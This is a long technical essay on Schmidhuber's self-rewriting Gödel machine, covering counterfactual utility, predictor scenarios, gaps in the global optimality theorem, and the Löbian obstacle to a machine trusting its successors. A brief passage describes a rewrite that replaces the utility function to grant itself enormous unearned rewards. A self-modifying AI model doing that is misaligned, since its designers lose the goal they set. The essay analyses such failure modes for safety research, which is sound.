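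The remedy works for the Gödel machine only if the designer defines utility for states that never occur. Equation (1) defines utility as the expected reward *given* a state, which in ordinary probability theory involves dividing by the state's probability. If the machine is certain to set switchbit to 1, the state where switchbit is 0 has probability zero, and the result is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant describe this failure in agents that know what they will do, as do Soares and Fallenstein.

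The designer can avoid the false "if" by starting from any state, applying the transition function $F$ cycle by cycle, and adding up the expected rewards. $F$ gives a next state for every state, including states that cannot occur. However, Schmidhuber's printed pointer axiom describes $s(t)$, the machine's actual history. The designer would have to replace it with an axiom that $F$ takes any state in which the pointer holds $n$ and no jump is due to a state in which the pointer holds $n+1$. Otherwise the machine could reason about the other branch only by supposing that it happens, which would bring back the false "if".

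Running the altered state forward exposes another gap in the definitions. At cycle $t_1$, check() has already set switchbit and is waiting to hand over control. As Schmidhuber describes the routine, it doesn't read the bit again before the handover. Taken literally, this means that switchprog would run even if the bit were replaced with 0 at that point, so the two utilities would be equal. An easy fix is for check() to read the bit once more after $t_1$ and return to the search if it finds a 0.

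With that repair, the old program resumes its search in the altered branch, but its memory is no longer consistent with its axioms. If it can reconstruct the last few thousand cycles, it can prove that check() set switchbit to 1, but it can also use state2theorem to read the bit as 0. This contradiction could lead it to install a ruinous rewrite. The utility of continuing to search would then include the damage from that rewrite, and a mediocre program in switchprog could win the comparison because of that damage.

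Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar distortion in an agent that nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent expects going right to turn out badly, because it would be malfunctioning by then, so it keeps going left. In the altered branch, a Gödel machine with probabilistic hardware axioms would likewise take the unexpected 0 as a sign of a hardware fault and might waste time on repairs.

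Their example isn't about switchbit, so applying it here relies on a deduction from Schmidhuber's definitions. A designer could reduce the problem by changing more of the state, so that the state looks as it would if check() had rejected the proof. But someone would then have to decide which other bits to change, which the notation $\oplus$ doesn't specify.

### An environment that has predicted the bit

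Both sides of the target theorem contain the same $Env(t_1)$. In this respect, replacing switchbit resembles what Soares and Fallenstein call a causal intervention, which means cutting an action off from its causes, setting it to a chosen value and working out only the effects. A commenter on the LessWrong post also compared the post's remedy to a causal intervention. Holding the environment fixed is usually right, since a rewrite at $t_1$ can't change whether it rained that morning.

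This comparison has a strange result if someone has read the machine's program. Suppose a sponsor has a copy of the starting program and a computer fast enough to predict switchbit. Just before $t_1$, the sponsor puts 1,000 units into an account if the prediction is 0, and nothing if it is 1. The machine collects the balance after $t_1$ in either case. The rewrite in switchprog is worth 10 units more than continuing to search.

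The account is part of $Env(t_1)$, so it holds the same amount on both sides of the inequality, and the rewrite is worth 10 units more than continuing to search. The machine proves this and sets the bit to 1. The sponsor predicted this and left the account empty, so the machine gains only 10 units. A machine whose program would have ignored the rewrite would have received 1,000 units.

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. Many decision theorists would say the machine chose correctly, because the account was already full or empty by $t_1$ and leaving the bit at 0 would only have lost the machine 10 units. Still, a machine can prove a true target theorem, act on it and end up poorer than a machine with a different starting program.

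If the machine had known of the sponsor before the sponsor copied its program, it could have rewritten itself to leave the bit at 0. The sponsor would then have copied the new program, so the target theorem could have held for that rewrite. Once the copy exists, the theorem can't hold for it. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail case illustrates this.

A researcher has an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them \$150 million unless the agent pays \$100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. Before the researcher decides, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would never pay. This rewrite would be useful because the researcher could predict it from the original code and would not release the virus.

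An agent that reasons by causal intervention rejects the rewrite. It treats the researcher's prediction as independent of its present choice, because the prediction comes from the old code. If the virus arrives, refusing to pay costs \$50 million more than paying, and if it never arrives, the rewrite changes nothing. The researcher foresees this and so releases the virus, and the agent pays \$100 million.

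Soares and Fallenstein make this argument against causal decision theory, but a Gödel machine reaches the same result because of how the target theorem is defined. The researcher's copy of the code is part of $Env(t_1)$ and yields the same prediction on both sides of the comparison. The never-pay program therefore has no higher utility than carrying on, and a machine with sound axioms can't prove that it does. The researcher doesn't need access to the machine's memory, since the designer could have handed over the code before cycle 1.

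Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to change the output of the agent's decision algorithm everywhere it runs, including in the researcher's copy. They concede that nobody has a fully satisfactory way to formalise this. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something logically impossible. Reasoning from an impossible supposition misled the agent in the five-and-ten problem. Replacing a single bit avoids such suppositions because it ignores how the program determines the bit, but a predictor's knowledge of the bit comes from that same program. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* accepts a similar drawback: when two agents can read each other's code, an agent built this way can miss the chance to cooperate.

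## What the global optimality theorem says and what it leaves out

A Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving a target theorem, and Schmidhuber proves that every such rewrite is "globally optimal". The result is Theorem 4.1 in the 2006 and 2009 versions and Theorem 2.1 in the version of December 2003:

*Let $u$ be any utility function that a designer can formalise, and assume that the axiom system $A$ is consistent. If the machine changes itself by running a switchprog that it identified by proving a target theorem, then starting this switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one later.*

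The proof takes one paragraph. In the argument below, $u_1$ is the utility with switchbit at 1 and $u_0$ is the utility with switchbit at 0, both at the cycle named in the target theorem.

1. The machine has proved from $A$ that $u_1 > u_0$.
2. With switchbit at 1, the machine runs the present switchprog, so $u_1$ is the utility of starting it.
3. With switchbit at 0, the old program keeps searching, so $u_0$ is the utility of waiting. It includes the benefit of every other switchprog that the searcher would later produce and run.
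4. If $u_1$ were not really higher than $u_0$, the machine could not have proved that it was, because $A$ is consistent.

Schmidhuber calls the machine "globally" optimal because of the claim about waiting, from which he concludes that it doesn't greedily take the first improvement it finds. The claim holds only if the machine resumes its search when switchbit is 0, which requires the small repair to the published check() routine. The appeal to consistency has a larger gap, which is easier to see with a numerical example.

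### Switching now or waiting

At cycle 200,000, the toy machine has a rewrite that doubles its solver's speed and keeps the searcher. Suppose the searcher would find a second rewrite 50,000 clock cycles later, whether or not the machine installs the first. The second rewrite removes the searcher, so the solver gets every cycle from then on, and doubles the solver's speed if the first rewrite hasn't already done so. Each rewrite takes 10,000 cycles to install.

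| Stage | Reward if the machine switches now | Reward if it waits |
|---|---|---|
| Installing the first rewrite | 0 (10,000 cycles) | No such stage |
| Searching for 50,000 cycles | 500 | 250 |
| Installing the second rewrite | 0 (10,000 cycles) | 0 (10,000 cycles) |
| Running the solver alone until the end | 14,600 (730,000 cycles) | 14,800 (740,000 cycles) |
| Total | 15,100 | 15,050 |

Switching now earns 50 units more. The faster solver earns an extra 250 during the search, but the extra installation takes 10,000 cycles in which the solver could later have earned 200.

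If the first installation took more than 12,500 cycles, it would lose more than 250 units, and waiting would be better. The target theorem would then be false, and a machine with sound axioms couldn't prove it. A greedy machine, which compared the faster solver with the old one and ignored later rewrites, would accept any installation shorter than 400,000 cycles. Schmidhuber's claim is right in this respect, because the target theorem rules out many rewrites that a greedy rule would accept.

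But the globally optimal rewrite isn't the best program the machine could run at cycle 200,000. If switchprog had held the second rewrite at that point, the machine would have earned 15,800 over the rest of its life instead of 15,100. This is consistent with the theorem, because the machine doesn't have the second rewrite yet, and it does better by installing the first one in the meantime than by waiting with the old solver.

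In the introduction to the December 2003 version, Schmidhuber is careful to call the rewrite the best one relative to the machine's resources and its initial search strategy. He is less careful in a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*, where he correctly explains that the machine must prove that further search isn't useful, but then adds that no alternative rewrite is even better. In the example, the theorem holds even though the second rewrite is better.

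### A valid proof of a false comparison

The last step of the proof wrongly assumes that a consistent system can't prove a false target theorem. Consistency only prevents $A$ from proving both the target theorem and its negation. If waiting is better, $A$ may still prove that switching is better, as long as it can't also prove that waiting is better.

Suppose the toy machine has an axiom that copying a block of memory takes one cycle, but its chip actually takes three. If installing a rewrite consists entirely of copying, each installation really takes 30,000 cycles. The machine proves that switching earns 15,100 and waiting 15,050, so it switches. In reality switching earns 14,300 and waiting would have earned 14,650. The "globally optimal" rewrite therefore leaves the machine 350 units worse off, even though its axioms are consistent and every step of the proof is valid.

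The theorem therefore needs the stronger premise that every target theorem $A$ proves is true. This is soundness, limited to the statements on which the machine acts. The axioms don't all have to be true. For example, a false axiom about an instruction that neither program ever uses is harmless, as long as no false target theorem follows from it.

Later work differs on whether to assume that the proof system is sound or only that it is consistent. Fallenstein and Soares explicitly make their result depend on soundness: their proof-checking agent does at least as well as its default policy if the theorems of its formal system are true. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) also assume a sound proof system when they describe the Gödel machine in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Zhang and colleagues assume only consistency, as Schmidhuber does. They extend his theorem to their own self-simulating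 programs on the grounds that consistency "turns the proof into a true utility comparison", so their version has the same gap.

A consistent system that can carry out basic arithmetic never proves a false result of a finite calculation, because it could also prove the correct result by doing the calculation, and would then contradict itself. So if $u_1$ and $u_0$ were the results of two finite calculations written out in full, consistency would guarantee that the machine compared them correctly. It wouldn't guarantee that the calculations described the machine's actual chip, and in the copying example they don't.

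Consistent axioms can include false open-ended statements even when they describe the hardware correctly. Suppose a sponsor checks every proof from the machine's original axioms, one after another, looking for a contradiction. The sponsor will keep the machine running until one is found, then pay it 1,000 units. The original axioms are consistent, so the sponsor will never find a contradiction, but the designer adds an axiom stating that the sponsor will.

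The extra axiom doesn't create a contradiction, because a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The machine can now prove that it should give up 900 units today and wait for the prize. It will wait forever, and no observation will refute the axiom, because the sponsor could always find a contradiction later.

### What the machine may never find

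Even with sound axioms, Theorem 4.1 applies only to rewrites that the machine makes. A machine that never proves a target theorem makes no rewrites, so it satisfies Theorem 4.1 trivially. A machine will never prove a target theorem if, for example, its reward doesn't depend on anything it does, since no rewrite can then be better than carrying on. Schmidhuber accepts that whether the machine ever proves a target theorem depends on its environment and utility function, and that one can construct cases where it never will.

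The toy machine shows how hard it can be to prove the target theorem even when it is true. With the other figures unchanged, switching now is better only if the second rewrite would take more than 40,000 further cycles to find. The machine therefore has to prove something about how long its own search will take and about any other rewrites the search might produce. It may be able to rule out some improbable proof techniques because the searcher's schedule gives them too little time. For the rest, it may have no quicker method than running the search for 40,000 cycles, which is the same as waiting.

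The theorem also doesn't imply that the search was worth the time it took, because the two futures being compared both begin after the search has used part of the machine's lifetime. The toy machine earned 8,900 in total, less than the 10,000 its solver would have earned alone, yet it could have made its rewrite after proving a true target theorem.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will use every good rewrite, because by Gödel's result some true target theorems may have no proof from $A$. Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, limits procedures for telling good programs from bad ones. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

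Moser and colleagues apply this idea to self-improvement. They score a program 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A "gate" is any procedure that always stops and either accepts or rejects a proposed new program. If the current program scores 0, one can write a new program that runs the gate on its own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program that is no improvement or rejects one that is. So no gate can accept every improvement and nothing else.

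A Gödel machine with sound axioms makes only the second kind of mistake, missing real improvements, but Moser and colleagues prove that under their scoring it misses infinitely many. With unlimited time, a program could list every improvement provable from $A$. No program can list every true improvement, because it would have to recognise all the current programs that score 0, including those that run forever without giving an answer. If the machine missed only finitely many improvements, a program could add them to the list of provable ones and so list every true improvement, which is impossible.

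A limited lifetime creates a similar problem for improvements that do have proofs. Under the same scoring, suppose a candidate program searches all proofs from $A$ of up to a billion symbols for a proof that the candidate itself is an improvement. It outputs 0 if it finds one and 1 if it doesn't. If $A$ is sound, no such proof exists, since the candidate would find it, output 0 and make the proved statement false. The candidate therefore outputs 1 and is an improvement. This can be proved from $A$ by following the candidate's search to the end, but any such proof has more than a billion symbols. A machine without the time or memory for a proof of that length will never adopt the candidate.

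Schmidhuber concedes that only improvements that are "trivial" in Rice's sense may be provable, and replies that many respected theorems in computer science are trivial in that sense too. He concedes more than he needs to, because Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, not a proof about a particular program, and the machine needs only one good rewrite at a time.

He also argues that the infinite domains in Rice's theorem hardly matter to a machine that will encounter a limited number of events. Moser and colleagues partly support him. If each candidate gets at most $T$ steps and the number of candidates is finite, a gate can run them all and will find any improvement that shows up within those $T$ steps. But the gate needs more than $T$ steps to do this, so a Gödel machine can't use it to compare programs over the rest of its life. The test would take longer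 than the machine's remaining life. The machine needs proofs that are much shorter than the futures they describe, and nothing guarantees that such proofs exist.

Schmidhuber also mentions Manuel Blum's 1967 speed-up theorem, which shows that some functions have no fastest program. For every program that computes such a function, another program is far faster on all but finitely many inputs. A machine that earned its reward by computing such a function forever might have no best program to find. The theorem matters less for a machine with a short life, because the finitely many exceptions may include every input it will ever receive.

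### A poor searcher makes optimality easy

The theorem compares a rewrite only with what the machine's own searcher would find, so a different searcher might have found a much better one. This standard is also easier to meet when the searcher is bad, because the alternatives it would find are worse.

Suppose the first rewrite takes 300,000 cycles to install, and the toy machine's searcher would never find anything else. Switching at cycle 200,000 earns 5,000 over the remaining life and waiting earns 4,000, so the rewrite is globally optimal. If the same machine had a searcher that would find the second rewrite after 50,000 cycles, switching would earn 9,300 and waiting would earn 15,050, so the first rewrite would no longer be globally optimal.

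Including the 1,000 units from the first 200,000 cycles, the machine with the poor searcher earns 6,000 units in its lifetime and the one with the good searcher earns 16,050. They have the same hardware and solver. If each can prove the relevant target theorems, both make only globally optimal rewrites.

BIOPS doesn't remove this dependence, because the constant hidden in its O() guarantee depends on which proof techniques the designer initially considered probable.

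### Whether people face the same limits

Schmidhuber's main reply to these limits is that people share them. He writes that if the starting program has no provably good rewrite, then humans won't find one either, and if it has one, the program can find and use it. He gives a similar answer about proofs that are hard to find. The machine will ignore improvements whose value is undecidable.

The claim that the program can find any provably good rewrite holds only if the machine runs long enough. If the search would take three million years, a human designer who can find the same rewrite in an afternoon has a real advantage.

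The claim about humans depends on what "provably" means. The machine can use only proofs from $A$, but mathematicians can change their axioms. Someone with good reasons to believe that $A$ is consistent can add its consistency as a new axiom and prove statements that can't be proved from $A$. The machine may add the same axiom only if it first proves from $A$ that doing so would raise its utility.

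People also adopt improvements without proving anything, and designers can build machines that do the same. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof with statistical evidence. One part of their system proposes changes, and a separate step confirms a change only if the evidence for it keeps the risk across the whole series of changes within a set limit. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modifies its own coding agents and judges them by benchmark results. Such systems can use improvements that a Gödel machine would have to ignore, but they will sometimes accept a change that makes them worse.

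The mistakes can also add up. Moser and colleagues describe a series of programs tested on tasks with a time limit. With ten tasks, the first program solves all ten but too slowly to score. Each update makes the program fast enough to score on one task but unable to solve another that it had solved slowly. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks solved has fallen from 10 to 5. A Gödel machine with sound axioms and a utility that counted slow successes would reject every update.

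A Gödel machine can still use evidence. Schmidhuber points out that it might prove that an experiment is worth doing, then use the result to earn more reward. But it must first have axioms from which the value of the experiment follows, whereas a person can try something on a hunch. His reply therefore works against a rival who also insists on proofs from $A$, but not against one willing to take a calculated risk.

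### At least as good

Schmidhuber notes that a similar optimality theorem holds for the relaxed target theorem, which replaces $u_1 > u_0$ with $u_1 \geq u_0$, if "higher than" is changed to "at least as high as". This version needs the same correction, because consistent axioms can prove a false "at least as good" just as they can prove a false "better".

If the toy machine's first installation takes exactly 12,500 cycles, switching and waiting both earn 15,050, so only the relaxed version permits the rewrite. The relaxed version also makes proofs a little easier. In the lever world, the machine no longer has to prove that it has some chance of surviving until the first press.

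The drawback is that a tie is now enough to allow a rewrite. If a machine's axioms imply that its reward doesn't depend on anything it does, every rewrite passes, including one that deletes the solver. This is harmless according to the axioms, but if they are wrong and the solver does matter, deleting it does damage that the strict version would have prevented.

Fallenstein and Soares also use "at least as good", but they compare a proposed action with a fixed default, such as doing nothing, instead of with continued search. Their agent doesn't have to predict what it would otherwise discover, so its proofs can be much simpler, but the guarantee is weaker. If the toy machine's default were to keep its old solver with no further rewrites, it would accept the 300,000-cycle installation even with a good searcher, and lose 5,750 units compared with waiting. Fallenstein and Soares note that if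 the default is to choose later actions by proof, their design becomes essentially a Gödel machine and the target theorems become very difficult to prove.

### Is the theorem true by definition?

Once soundness replaces consistency as the assumption, the proof of Theorem 4.1 becomes very short. The machine switches only after proving that switching beats waiting, and whatever it proves is true, so switching beats waiting. A similar theorem would hold for a machine that sells shares only after proving that selling is better than holding them, but nobody could use that theorem to work out when to sell.

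In his blog post *Godel Machines*, Michael Zhang makes a related complaint. He writes that assuming a searcher that can compute this expected utility "almost feels like cheating", and argues that if a Gödel machine would amount to artificial general intelligence, building one must be as hard as building that. The searcher doesn't have to compute either utility, as the lever example showed. But neither the example nor the theorem explains how to build a searcher that finds such proofs in more complex worlds.

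The charge of triviality is largely fair to the proof, but less so to the design. The theorem isn't true purely by definition, because it holds only if $u_0$ is really the utility of waiting, and a designer can get this wrong. For example, without the line that repairs check(), the comparison isn't between switching and waiting, so the theorem can fail.

Because the comparison is defined this way, a proof that one rewrite is worthwhile also covers all later rewrites. In the toy example, the machine earns 14,600 of its 15,100 units after installing the second rewrite, so a proof that the first is worthwhile has to take the second into account. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of self-improvement into one, since the machine needs no separate procedure for improving how it improves itself. But the proof must then cover the behaviour of a program that will act on proofs,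 which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

The same rule protects the machine's goal. A program in switchprog might replace the utility function with one that gives enormous rewards for nothing. The machine evaluates that program using its present utility function, which assigns those rewards no value, so if its axioms are sound, it can't prove that the rewards make the replacement worthwhile.

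Some optimality results in this field rule out much less. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, examine Pareto optimality, which had been one of the arguments for AIXI. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. They prove that when the environments include all computable ones, every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always does nothing, because for any rival policy, some environment rewards the original policy's action at the first point where the two differ. Global optimality does exclude some rewrites. If the searcher would find the second rewrite in 50,000 cycles, global optimality rules out the first as soon as installing it takes 12,500 cycles or more.

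## Whether the machine can trust its own future proofs

A proof of a target theorem also covers all the later rewrites that the present one affects, which is why Schmidhuber writes that all the "meta-levels" of self-improvement collapse into one. This makes the proof harder to find. If the new program keeps a proof searcher, its reward will depend partly on later rewrites, based on proofs that don't exist yet. Since the machine can't examine those proofs, it needs a general argument, such as that the new program will rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile, and that whatever it proves is true. The first claim follows from the code of check(). The second is about the machine's own axioms, and logic severely limits what the machine can prove about them.

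### Löb's theorem

Let $\Box P$ mean "the system has a proof of $P$". Then $\Box P \rightarrow P$ means that if the system proves $P$, $P$ is true. Every such statement is true for a sound system. But by Löb's theorem, which caused the trouble in the five-and-ten problem, a consistent system can prove $\Box P \rightarrow P$ only when it can already prove $P$.

One way to derive it uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem:

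1. Suppose that a system $A$ proves $\Box P \rightarrow P$.
2. Add "$P$ is false" to $A$ as an axiom, and call the result $B$. Since $P$ is false in $B$, $B$ proves that $A$ has no proof of $P$.
3. If $A$ has no proof of $P$, adding "$P$ is false" can't cause a contradiction. $B$ can follow this reasoning too, so $B$ proves that $B$ is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. So "$P$ is false" contradicts $A$, which means that $A$ proves $P$.

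Let $P$ be the statement that the machine should delete its solver and do nothing from then on. A cautious designer would like the machine to be able to prove that if it ever proves $P$, then $P$ is true, but a machine that could prove this could also prove $P$.

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) defines a tiling agent as one that will approve building agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such an agent runs into Gödel's limits, because the agent has to approve a successor that reasons as it does. The paper introduced this difficulty as the Löbian obstacle.

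### An agent that checks suggestions

Fallenstein and Soares analyze the obstacle using an agent much simpler than a Gödel machine. The agent makes one observation $o$ and takes one action $a$, which may include rewriting itself. A fallback policy gives a default action for every observation. An untrusted program, the suggester, may propose a different action, with a proof in some formal theory $T$ that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof, and the agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid and the default action otherwise.

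Suppose that $a$ replaces the agent with a new one of the same design, which has its own fallback policy and checks proofs in a theory $T'$. The expected utility of $a$ is then

$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\cdot EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\cdot EU'(o', \pi'(o'))$$

Here $P'(o')$ is the probability that the new agent will observe $o'$, $\pi'(o')$ is the action it will then take, and $EU'$ is the expected utility of that action. The term with the asterisk covers cases where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, such as when an engineer pulls out a memory chip. The Gödel machine's published axioms have no such term.

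The old agent can try to justify the rewrite as follows:

1. The new fallback policy is, on average, at least as good as the old one.
2. After any observation, the new agent either follows its fallback policy or takes an action that $T'$ proves to be at least as good.
3. Whatever $T'$ proves about such actions is true.
4. The new agent therefore does at least as well as its fallback policy, and so at least as well as the old one.

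Step 1 is about the world, and the old agent can establish step 2 by reading the new agent's code. Step 3 needs an axiom of trust, which Fallenstein and Soares write as

$$T \vdash \forall n: \Box_{T'}\varphi(n) \rightarrow \varphi(n)$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves". The formula states that $T$ proves, for every property $\varphi$ and every number $n$, that if $T'$ proves that $n$ has the property, then $n$ does have it. (Numbers can stand for actions and observations here.)

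If the new agent keeps using the old theory, as one would expect, then $T' = T$ and $T$ needs the required axiom about itself. Logicians know how to construct such a theory, but it is inconsistent. If $\varphi(n)$ is "0 = 1", the axiom states that if $T$ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. Since 0 isn't 1, this means that $T$ is consistent, and by Gödel's theorem a consistent $T$ can't prove that. Löb's theorem shows the problem more directly, since $T$ would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy there is.

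If the agent instead uses a standard theory without the axiom of trust, such as the usual axioms of set theory (ZFC), it can't justify step 3. It then can't justify replacing itself with a nearly identical agent with this argument, even if the change is obviously safe.

### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares also describe the problem without formal logic, in an example they call the procrastination paradox. An agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or it can do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will be pressed later. The button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent waits. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

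An agent that uses plain ZFC presses the button at once. Its default is to press, and it can't justify waiting because it can't prove that its next version will act sensibly. The Löbian obstacle therefore protects this agent from the paradox, and a method that removes the obstacle has to prevent the paradox in some other way.

A Gödel machine's finite lifetime gives it some protection against endlessly putting off pressing the button. If the machine might stop running before the next step, waiting risks leaving the button unpressed. If its last step is known in advance, it can wait until then without harm, but it must press the button at that step because no later version will exist to do so. But a deadline doesn't make the machine safe if its theory is inconsistent. An axiom stating that everything the machine proves is true would make the theory inconsistent, so the machine could prove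 any target theorem, including one for removing the button.

### Two arguments against Gödel machines

In this framework, a Gödel machine is a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester-verifier agent. Fallenstein and Soares conclude from this that the machine can't prove that a successor is safe if the successor checks proofs in the same theory, because it would have to prove that theory's consistency. Without such a proof, the machine can't rule out that a contradiction in the axioms would lead the successor to adopt a ruinous rewrite.

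If the machine's theory were inconsistent, the old program could later prove a target theorem for any program at all, and it might happen to pick the best one possible. The machine can't rule this out, so Fallenstein and Soares also conclude that it can't prove any action strictly better than continuing to run the old program.

"Any" is too strong, as the lever example shows. The old program couldn't start pressing the lever for at least 50,000 cycles, which is too late to catch up even if it found an optimal policy by luck. The machine doesn't have to trust any later proof, as long as the 50,000-cycle minimum comes from the time the old program needs to write and check any proof, valid or lucky.

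The argument does apply when a rewrite is good but not the best. Suppose that switchprog presses the lever once every 11 cycles instead of every 10, starting after 1,000 cycles. With 200,000 cycles left, it would earn about 18,090 units. An old program that switched to the ideal policy after 50,000 cycles would earn 15,000, so the machine can still prove that the rewrite is better. With 1,000,000 cycles left, the rewrite would earn about 90,818 units and the old program 95,000. The rewrite may still be the better choice, because the searcher may have no real prospect of finding the ideal policy. But to prove this, the machine would have to show that the searcher won't find it through a contradiction either. The two programs earn the same amount when 540,000 cycles are left. The longer the machine has left to run, the closer to ideal a rewrite must be for this kind of proof to work.

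A rewrite can also avoid the problem by leaving the later search unchanged. Suppose it speeds up the solver while the searcher tries the same proof techniques at the same cycles. The same later rewrites, good or ruinous, then follow whether or not the machine installs this one, so the machine only has to compare the rewards it would collect before them in each case. This is difficult to arrange, because installing the rewrite must not delay the search, and no later proof may depend on the parts of the solver that changed.

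### The faster searcher again

Schmidhuber expects the machine to easily prove the value of a rewrite that speeds up one of the proof searcher's subroutines, but such a rewrite yields no reward by itself and only lets later rewrites happen sooner.

Suppose the toy machine's solver earns 1 unit every 200 clock cycles, and a faster searcher would find the next rewrite after 50,000 cycles instead of 100,000. If the next rewrite doubles the solver's speed, having it 50,000 cycles sooner gains 250 units. If it disables the solver, having it sooner loses 250 units. Even an exact figure for the time saved is therefore not enough to determine whether the faster searcher is an improvement.

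A person looking at the machine can conclude that if its axioms are sound, its searcher won't approve rewrites that are expected to do harm. But the machine would need to prove this about its own axioms, which Löb's theorem prevents. Schmidhuber's claim can still hold in special cases, for instance if the machine's axioms describe its environment well enough to prove that any later rewrite within reach would be harmless. Otherwise the argument from soundness fails, and he doesn't give another.

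This also weakens the claim about meta-levels. Target theorems are easiest to prove when later rewrites don't affect the comparison, and hardest when the rewrite is meant to improve the machine's ability to improve itself.

### Trusting only the proofs it has time to write

A machine with a finite lifetime can only write proofs up to some length, say $n$ symbols. Showing that its axioms lead to no contradiction within $n$ symbols would be enough for it to trust those proofs. A contradiction that takes $10^{100}$ symbols to derive will never affect it, because it can't write a proof that long.

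Gödel's theorem doesn't forbid this. There are finitely many strings of up to $n$ symbols, so a machine with consistent axioms could check each of them and turn the whole check into a proof. But as *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) notes, the number of strings grows exponentially with $n$. There are about $10^{301}$ strings of 1,000 bits.

Pavel Pudlák's *The Lengths of Proofs* (1998) describes a much shorter route. A consistent system can't define truth for all its own statements, but it can define truth for statements up to a certain complexity. It can then prove that its axioms of that complexity are true and that its rules lead from true statements to true ones. From this it proves, one size at a time from 0 to $n$, that every line of a proof of that size is true. Since "0 = 1" isn't true, no proof of size $n$ contains it. The length of this argument is at most polynomial in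 $n$, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. This holds for ZFC and for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. For many theories with finitely many axioms, the length grows only in proportion to $n$.

Pudlák and Harvey Friedman also showed that in any sufficiently strong consistent theory whose axioms are easy to recognise, a proof that no contradiction can be derived within $n$ symbols must itself be longer than $n^\varepsilon$, for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above 0. If the logic lets a proof name objects it has shown to exist, this lower limit rises to order $n/(\log n)^2$, which is much closer to $n$. Ignoring constant factors and taking logarithms to base 2, that is about 2,500 symbols for $n$ = 1,000,000, compared with about 1,000,000 for the best known method where it applies.

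So a finite lifetime makes it possible for the machine to prove that its future proofs can be trusted, though doing so takes computation. Pudlák's method suits the machine well because it shows that every line of a short proof is true, and the machine's later target theorems need to be true. The method relies on the machine's own axioms, however, so it would also prove a false hardware axiom true. The argument is very repetitive, so a short proof technique could print it, and BIOPS might give such a technique a reasonable share of its time.

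The difficulty is that proofs can get longer in each phase, because BIOPS doubles every technique's allowance. Suppose a technique uses its whole allowance in phase 20 to show that proofs as long as its own can be trusted. By phase 25, other techniques of the same probability can write proofs 32 times as long, which the earlier argument doesn't cover.

A designer could instead make check() reject any proof of more than $n$ symbols for the rest of the machine's life, so that one argument would cover all later proofs. The limit would have to be in both the starting program and the rewrite, because the machine also has to reason about what the old program would do. But the machine would have to ignore every improvement whose proof is longer than $n$ symbols. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* similarly gives up exact self-verification and aims only for approximate trust in a successor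 over a limited period.

Moser and colleagues explain why a time limit also helps a gate that tests programs instead of proving things about them. Testing all the candidates takes longer than any one candidate is allowed to run, so a candidate that runs the whole test itself in order to do the opposite of what the test predicts can't finish in time to score.

### Why one proof can't cover every limit

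It would be far cheaper to prove once, for every $k$ at the same time, that proofs of up to $k$ symbols can be trusted. The machine could then insert whatever number it needed. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, shows what goes wrong. Let $\Box_k\,p(k)$ mean that the system can prove the statement $p(k)$ in at most $k$ symbols. If the system proves

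$$\forall k: \Box_k\, p(k) \rightarrow p(k)$$

then there is some threshold $\hat{k}$ such that it also proves $p(k)$ for every $k$ above $\hat{k}$. The theorem still holds if the limit on proof length grows much more slowly than $k$. With an efficient way of encoding proofs, it only has to outgrow the logarithm of $k$.

Let $p(k)$ be the statement that a machine able to write proofs of $k$ symbols should delete its solver. If the machine could prove, for all $k$ at once, that $p(k)$ is true whenever it has a short proof, it could also prove $p(k)$ for every large enough $k$. A sound system therefore can't prove the general statement when $p(k)$ is false for large $k$, even though it may be able to prove each case separately.

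This agrees with Pudlák's lower bound. Someone with a general proof could prove the case for a particular $k$ by adding roughly as many symbols as $k$ has digits. For large $k$, the resulting proof would be shorter than $k^\varepsilon$, which the lower bound rules out for consistency statements. The machine needs a separate proof for each length it wants to trust, and greater lengths need longer proofs.

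Löb's theorem can also be useful. Critch's example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. His program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a proof of up to $k$ symbols that the opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot cooperate with each other when $k$ is large, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. Critch reports that none of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked gave a correct argument for what would happen. The code guarantees that a short proof of cooperation leads to cooperation, which is the condition in Löb's theorem, so the proof exists.

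Critch's result depended on assumptions about how efficiently the proof system can handle its own proofs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) gives a version for a specific formal system that doesn't need to assume any of these, and also derives cooperation between two copies of a similar program.

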